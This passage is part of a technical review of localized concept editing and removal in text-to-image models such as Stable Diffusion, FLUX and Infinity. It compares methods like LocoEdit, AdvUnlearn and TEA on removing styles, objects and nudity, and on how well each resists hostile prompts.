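The matrix $M$ depends only on the prompts and $\lambda$. Basu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for keys and values in every model, so within a model the same $M$ applies to both matrices in each layer of the window. In effect, the edit passes every prompt vector through $M$ before it enters those layers and leaves the other layers unchanged. LocoEdit is thus a permanent version of LocoGen's prompt swap, except that $M$ mostly changes vectors resembling the edited concept, while the swap replaces the whole prompt.

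Other researchers had already used closed-form edits. TIME, by Orgad and colleagues, changes the key and value matrices in all the cross-attention layers. UCE, by Gandikota and colleagues, also edits cross-attention, and ReFACT, by Arad and colleagues, edits the text encoder.

| Method | Weights it changes | How it changes them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | UNet | Fine-tuning |
| ESD | UNet | Fine-tuning |
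| TIME | Key and value matrices in all cross-attention layers | Closed-form edit |
| UCE | Cross-attention layers | Closed-form edit |
| ReFACT | Text encoder | Closed-form edit |
| Diff-QuickFix | Output matrix of the text encoder's first self-attention layer | Closed-form edit |
| LocoEdit | Key and value matrices in a window of at most 5 cross-attention layers | Closed-form edit |

LocoEdit differs from TIME mainly in editing only a few located layers, so the most relevant comparison is between editing those layers and editing all of them. Basu and colleagues report that editing all layers sometimes gave wrong results for objects and facts where the localized edit succeeded. They show this with sample images but give no scores. They also don't test edits to other windows of the same size, although they had tested edits to other single layers with Diff-QuickFix.

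LocoEdit worked on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1, OpenJourney and SD-XL. It updated facts about equally well on all four but lowered the style score less on v2.1 and SD-XL than on the other two. On v1.5, it matched Diff-QuickFix and the fine-tuning methods for style, did better than Diff-QuickFix for facts and did slightly worse for objects. Basu and colleagues attribute the weaker object result to LocoEdit altering an object's trademarked features without replacing the whole object. This may be right, but a smaller drop in score could also mean a less complete edit.

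They also tested both closed-form methods on 320 ordinary prompts, which combined 80 common objects with four locations. The table gives the average CLIP-Score multiplied by 100.

| Model | After a style edit | After an object edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.04 | 30.04 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit | 29.99 | 29.40 |

A LocoEdit style edit had almost no measurable effect on these prompts. Object edits lowered scores more for both methods, and LocoEdit's advantage there was only 0.08 points. All the drops are small, but an average over everyday scenes would show little of the damage to concepts closely related to the edited one, such as a painter similar to Van Gogh.

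### Why LocoEdit fails on DeepFloyd

LocoGen found controlling layers in DeepFloyd, and they varied with the prompt. But editing those layers made the model produce images with no recognizable content.

Basu and colleagues attribute this to the T5 text encoder. In T5, unlike in CLIP, a token can also draw on the tokens after it, so the vectors for "house" and "style" may carry part of Van Gogh's style. LocoEdit redirects only the last subject token, which leaves the information in the other tokens unchanged. Redirecting every token might remove the style, but Basu and colleagues expect it would destroy much of the rest of the prompt too.

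Basu and colleagues' attention maps confirm that T5 passes information from later words to earlier ones. This explains only part of the failure. If the style survived in the other tokens, the edited model should still produce images in Van Gogh's style, but it stops producing recognizable images. They present the explanation as a hypothesis and leave a fast editing method for such models to future work.

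### Switching off neurons

Basu and colleagues removed an artist's style from Stable Diffusion v1.5 by switching off neurons, without replacing the style with another. They chose the neurons by z-score, which measures how much a neuron's average response differs between prompts with and without the artist's name, relative to how much its responses vary.

Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also lowered image quality. One hundred neurons is about 8% of the 1,280. Switching one off removes its contribution for every word in the prompt, including "house" and "tree", whereas LocoEdit's changes depend on how closely a word's vector resembles the edited one. That difference probably accounts for much of the loss in quality.

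The test covered six artists, including Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, with roughly ten prompts for each. Basu and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the neurons and to measure the result, so it's unclear how well switching off those neurons would work on new prompts. The experiment is better evidence that a few neurons respond strongly to an artist's name than that switching them off is a practical way to remove a style.

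### Localized fine-tuning

The group returned to training for diffusion transformers. Zarei and colleagues applied the Concept Ablation procedure to PixArt-α but updated only the blocks with the highest attention contribution.

The researchers don't say why they gave up closed-form edits, but the model's design suggests two reasons. PixArt-α uses a T5 text encoder, as DeepFloyd does, so redirecting the last subject token might fail there too. Also, the formulas above work because each edited matrix is a linear map with a known input and a desired output. The located unit here is a whole transformer block, which contains several matrices with nonlinear steps between them, and no such formula gives the best values for all of them together. Training can adjust the whole block without anyone specifying which token carries the concept.

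The training data come from the model itself. To remove Batman, for example, the researchers generate an image $x$ from a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a character running". They then pair it with the prompt $c^*$, "a photo of the Batman running", and train with the usual denoising loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*,t)\right\|_2^2 .$$

Here $x_t$ is the neutral image with noise added. The model gradually learns to draw an ordinary character when the prompt names Batman. The aim is the same as in LocoEdit, but the researchers specify the desired image instead of the desired vector.

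For the style experiments, the researchers chose the 30 artists whose styles PixArt-α reproduced best and removed each style by training 5 of the model's 28 blocks. After 200 training steps, the styles had disappeared about as thoroughly as with full fine-tuning. Localized training did less harm to other concepts and to general image quality, which the researchers measured with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical comparison of generated and real images. It was also 15 to 20% faster than full fine-tuning and used about 30% less memory.

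These savings are modest for a method that trains fewer than a fifth of the blocks, because most of the computation remains even when the other blocks' weights stay fixed. Every image still has to pass through all 28 blocks, and the training signal has to travel back from the output to the earliest block being trained.

Editing five blocks was enough here, although suppressing Van Gogh's style in the same model by swapping prompts took about 12. The figures may differ because swapping the prompt only withholds the artist's name from a block, while training can make the block counteract a style that enters elsewhere. The number of blocks that need editing can therefore differ from the number that carry the concept.

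Zarei and colleagues compare the five located blocks with all 28, but not with five others, which is the main gap in the evidence. Training fewer weights usually disturbs a model less, wherever those weights are, so a comparison with five randomly chosen blocks would show how much of the benefit comes from localization.

The researchers used the same approach to add knowledge. With a method called DreamBooth, they trained the model on a few photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, and linked that subject to a new identifier word. They first located the blocks for dogs in general, then trained only 9 of the model's 28 blocks. Training only these blocks beat full fine-tuning on every measure. The model followed prompts such as a request for the dog "in origami style" more closely, and breeds like huskies and golden retrievers kept more of their own appearance.

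### Later work

*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (October 2026), from researchers at UCLA and Carnegie Mellon, extends localized fine-tuning to image generators that build a picture from coarse to fine. Restricting updates to 5% of positions reduced memory use by 38.5% and training time by 82.9%. The researchers also compared training with swapping in a neutral prompt at the same positions. On the model Infinity-8B, swapping reduced nudity detections from 211 to 55, and training reduced them to 75. But swapping worsened the FID on ordinary images from 29.3 to 52.4, while training worsened it only to 29.9.

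The Maryland group and Adobe have also worked on controlling the strength of an edit. In *SliderEdit*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied FLUX-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, which edit pictures according to written instructions. A user might ask such a model to make a woman laugh and make her hair curly, but can't easily say how curly. The researchers found that they could cancel one instruction by replacing its tokens' vectors inside the model with those of an empty padding token. Partial replacement weakened the change, though not smoothly.

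SliderEdit trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to cancel an instruction. With the adapter on, the model should respond to the full prompt as the original model would if that instruction were missing. Scaling the adapter down gradually restores the requested change, and a negative scale exaggerates it. One adapter works for many instructions and needs only 1,000 to 8,000 training examples. SliderEdit locates an instruction in particular tokens instead of particular layers. It doesn't remove anything from the model, because the original weights stay the same and the user can turn the adapter off.

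## Concept removal as a safety tool

To serve as a safety tool, an edit has to stop the unwanted content however someone words the prompt, without affecting anything else the model can generate. It also has to last after the developer releases the weights and work on current models.

The group's tests include little harmful content. In its 2023 and 2024 papers, the group edited styles, objects and facts. In the 2025 paper, it located knowledge of nudity and gore but tested removal mainly on artistic styles. Success with styles may not carry over to harmful content, because an artist's style usually has a name that an edit can redirect, whereas people can ask for nudity in many words.

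### Prompts that avoid the name

The group acknowledges that its edits depend on the prompt's wording. After "Eiffel Tower" is removed, the tower still appears in scenes of Paris, and removing Van Gogh doesn't affect the prompt "Starry Night painting". Basu and colleagues show images for ten Van Gogh prompts from the model with ten concepts removed. All ten prompts name the artist, including the one about *The Starry Night*, so the images can't show how the edit handles indirect requests. Diff-QuickFix also leaves the concept in the UNet, so the concept can return.

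Researchers also test removal with prompts designed to bring the removed content back. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, after removing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion v1.4. The prompts succeeded 96% of the time against UCE, which edits cross-attention as LocoEdit does, and 72% of the time against Concept Ablation, which Zarei and colleagues later localized. The study did not test Diff-QuickFix or LocoEdit, so these results are only for related methods.

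### LocoEdit on current models

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) tested LocoEdit on newer models: two diffusion transformers, Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5) and FLUX, and two sizes of Infinity, which does not use diffusion. The paper also introduces a competing method, BLOCK, so its authors had an interest in the outcome.

Kumar and colleagues could not run LocoEdit on SD3.5 and FLUX in its original form, because LocoGen doesn't suit models whose text vectors change from layer to layer. Instead, they took 100 ordinary captions, set the keys and values to zero in three adjacent layers at a time, and measured how far the CLIP-Score fell. On this basis, they chose layers 18 to 20 in SD3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX.

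The replacement finds layers that matter for following prompts in general, whereas LocoGen finds layers that control a particular kind of concept. The results for these two models therefore test LocoEdit's formula in layers that LocoGen might not have chosen. The formula may also fit these models poorly, because it changes a layer's response to the text encoder's original vector, and in SD3.5 earlier layers have already altered that vector by layer 18.

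To measure removal, the researchers asked LLaVA to name the style or object in each image. The table gives the percentage of images in which it did not name the target. Unedited models also fail to produce the requested style quite often, so the removal figures mean little without the unedited models' failure rate as a baseline.

| Model | Style, unedited | Style, after LocoEdit | Object, unedited | Object, after LocoEdit |
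|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | 37.9 | 41.5 | 5.7 | 37.9 |
| FLUX | 68.2 | 66.5 | 4.7 | 35.8 |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2 | 81.3 | 4.4 | 85.7 |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8 | 80.1 | 3.6 | 88.7 |

LocoEdit removed almost no style from SD3.5 or FLUX. It did better with objects, but most of the targeted objects still appeared. BLOCK raised style removal to 69.6% on SD3.5 and 88.6% on FLUX. It substitutes a transcoder for the layer through which text enters the image network, then redirects the concept's features to those of an empty token.

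The Infinity results are more interesting because these models feed the same text vectors to every cross-attention layer, as LocoGen assumes. LocoEdit removed most of the targeted objects but also did a lot of damage. After a style edit, LLaVA recognized the objects in only 62 to 63% of images, down from about 96%. Infinity uses a version of T5, the type of encoder that Basu and colleagues blamed for LocoEdit's failure on DeepFloyd. LocoEdit can clearly affect a model with such an encoder, though some of the apparent removal is probably general damage.

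Kumar and colleagues also tested removing nudity. On FLUX, using a standard set of prompts from real users, LocoEdit lowered nudity detections from 605 to 335, while UCE lowered them to 173 and BLOCK to 153. LocoEdit changed ordinary images less than UCE, with an FID of 26.7 against 30.7, but BLOCK did better than LocoEdit on both measures.

LocoEdit gave very little protection against hostile prompts on SD3.5. The researchers used four sets of prompts, which succeeded 58% to 67% of the time on the unedited model. LocoEdit lowered the success rate by less than 3 percentage points on three sets and by about 9 on the fourth. BLOCK was the best method in the comparison, but the prompts still succeeded 25% to 37% of the time against it.

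LocoEdit's main advantage on these models is its speed. Finding the layers took five to seven minutes on the two diffusion transformers, and each edit then took half a second. BLOCK needed at least an hour and a half of preparation for the same models and added about half a second to every image.

### Edits that accumulate

A developer is unlikely to know in advance every concept that will need to be removed. Artists may object one at a time, so each new removal edits a model that earlier removals have already changed. When Kumar and colleagues used LocoEdit to remove up to ten objects in succession, a score combining removal and preservation fell by more than 30 points on SD3.5 and Infinity-8B.

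Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, removed 100 celebrities one after another from Stable Diffusion v1.4, replacing each with "person", and checked whether the model could still draw 100 others. They used a vision-language model to identify the person in each image. FID here measures how much images from unrelated prompts differ from those of the unedited model.

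| Method | Removed celebrities recognized (%) | Other celebrities recognized (%) | FID on unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0 | 70.6 | 0 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 241.4 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 616.5 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 46.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.7 |

UCE and RECE, both closed-form methods, removed every target by ruining the model, which then produced black images or noise even for unrelated scenes. Concept Ablation, which relies on training, also lost all the celebrities it should have kept, so sequential training has the same weakness. SPEED, a newer closed-form method, preserved most of those celebrities but greatly changed unrelated images. The researchers' own method is CEASE.

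The mathematics explains how small side effects can become large ones. A closed-form edit for a single target has the form $\Delta_i=\alpha_i\beta_i^\top$. For a prompt vector $c$, the number $\beta_i^\top c$ sets how strongly the edit acts, and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which it moves the layer's output. After $N$ edits, the squared size of the total shift is

$$\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i c\right\|_2^2=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\beta_i^\top c)(\beta_j^\top c)(\alpha_i^\top\alpha_j).$$

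With 100 edits, this sum has 100 terms for single edits and 9,900 for pairs. If the edits all move the output equally far in unrelated directions, the pair terms vanish and the total shift is 10 times that of one edit, compared with 100 times if they all move it in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues traced the interference to two causes. The edits' output directions overlapped, and the edits repeatedly changed the shared replacement, "person". CEASE keeps the replacement's vector fixed. When it detects interference, it also removes the part of each new edit that lies along the main directions of earlier edits.

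Wu and colleagues did not test either Maryland method. But Diff-QuickFix and LocoEdit both make changes of this form when they edit one concept, so they are probably vulnerable to the same problem. Their penalty on large changes gives limited protection, because it is calculated for each new edit relative to the already edited weights.

A developer who keeps the original weights can avoid some of the damage by recomputing a single edit for the whole list of concepts, as Basu and colleagues did for 50 artists. Kumar and colleagues found that removing concepts together worked better than removing them one at a time, although LocoEdit fell further behind BLOCK as the list grew.

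### Whether the content is gone

Research on memorized images has challenged the idea that removing a few located weights removes the content. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) studied training images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 can reproduce almost exactly. They tested two methods that locate the weights responsible for such an image and prune them (set them to zero). One, NeMo, prunes neurons in the value layers of cross-attention. The other, based on the Wanda technique, prunes weights in the output layers of feed-forward blocks.

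Given the original captions, the unpruned model reproduced 98% of the memorized images. Pruning lowered this to 20% with NeMo and to zero with Wanda, but further tests showed that most of the images were still in the pruned models. The same tests almost never produced images that the model hadn't memorized, so the results were not just an artifact of the testing.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that different pruning methods pick inconsistent sets of weights for the same memorized image, and that the model can produce that image through different patterns of internal activity. They conclude that memorization is not inherently local. Fine-tuning the whole model removed the images more reliably than pruning selected weights.

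This is a good reason to doubt that a localized edit deletes a concept rather than just hiding it. The Maryland group's own search methods also identified different layers as important, although they measured different things. But the new evidence doesn't directly refute the group's results, because it concerns pruning methods that other groups developed, and the Maryland edits redirect a concept instead of setting weights to zero.

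The targets differ too. Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguish removing a memorized image from removing a concept. A model should still be able to draw cars after losing one memorized photograph of a car, but not after losing the concept. A model learns a style from many pictures, and its knowledge of that style could be more or less concentrated than its memory of one photograph. The experiments cover only Stable Diffusion v1.4, the one model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts.

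### Training the text encoder

Some later methods train the text encoder to resist hostile prompts. Papers on these methods cite the 2023 Maryland finding that knowledge of visual attributes is concentrated in the encoder and dispersed in the UNet.

Zhang and colleagues developed one of these methods, AdvUnlearn, in 2024. It alternates between finding prompts that restore the concept and training the model to resist them, using 243 ordinary prompts to help preserve image quality. When they used it to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4, hostile prompts still worked 65% of the time if they trained the UNet, but 21% of the time if they trained the text encoder instead. Training the text encoder also gave slightly better image quality.

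Removing nudity raised FID from 16.7 to 19.3 and lowered CLIP-Score from 0.311 to 0.290. Removing Van Gogh's style raised FID to only 17.0, and hostile prompts succeeded only 2% of the time. A stronger attack raised the success rates to 39% for nudity and 28% for Van Gogh.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many encoder layers they trained. For styles and objects, training only the first layer worked well, which fits the location Basu and colleagues had found by causal tracing. For nudity, training only the first few layers gave too little protection, and training more layers improved robustness. The first-layer finding therefore seems to hold for the concepts the Maryland group edited, but not for nudity, the most safety-relevant concept in this test.

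Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, use a faster procedure. They write pairs of prompts, such as "topless woman in garden" and "woman in floral summer dress in garden". A small network called a discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the encoder's vectors, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A further training term keeps the vectors of the safe prompts close to their original values. The idea rests on a bound,

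$$R_{\text{concept}}\le R_{\text{safe}}+\tfrac{1}{2}d,$$

where each $R$ is the probability that a set of prompts produces the unwanted content. The quantity $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the largest difference, over a suitable class of classifiers, between the shares of concept and safe prompts that a classifier flags. For example, if safe prompts never produce nudity and this difference is at most 5 percentage points, the concept prompts produce nudity at most 5% of the time. The bound applies to the average over a given set of prompts, so it can't guarantee the result for a hostile prompt of another kind.

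The table shows the results for nudity on three sets of hostile prompts, with CLIP-Score multiplied by 100.

| Model and method | Average success of hostile prompts (%) | CLIP-Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, unedited | 92.6 | 31.45 | – |
| UCE | 43.4 | 31.28 | 11.75 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4 | 29.17 | 14.37 |
| TEA | 1.1 | 30.72 | 13.96 |
| SD3.5, unedited | 42.8 | 32.25 | – |
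| TEA on SD3.5 | 7.5 | 31.13 | 11.03 |

On the older model, TEA matched AdvUnlearn's protection with less loss of quality, and it trained in about 5 seconds, compared with 15 hours for AdvUnlearn. UCE preserved ordinary images better than either, but hostile prompts got past it far more often.

Farashah and colleagues also moved two encoders trained for SD3.5 into FLUX without further training. Hostile prompts then succeeded 24.5% of the time, down from 66.2%. Some of the remaining successes were false alarms, because the nudity detector also flagged clothed people.

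One experiment by Farashah and colleagues is relevant to the Maryland edits, which redirect only the last subject token. When they trained only the tokens that name the concept, hostile prompts succeeded 11.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.4, compared with 1.1% when they trained every token. They think this is because attention spreads the concept to other tokens, where it can still influence the image. Basu and colleagues had suggested a similar reason for LocoEdit's failure on DeepFloyd. However, training every token did more harm to ordinary images.

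TEA may work on SD3.5 because the prompt has to pass through the text encoders before it can affect the image. Its success doesn't show that these encoders have a single causal layer like the one in Stable Diffusion v1, since TEA trains all three of them, including T5. Like Diff-QuickFix, TEA leaves the image network unchanged, so the network may still be able to draw the removed content. Farashah and colleagues did not test whether the removal survives further training of released weights, which they leave to future work.
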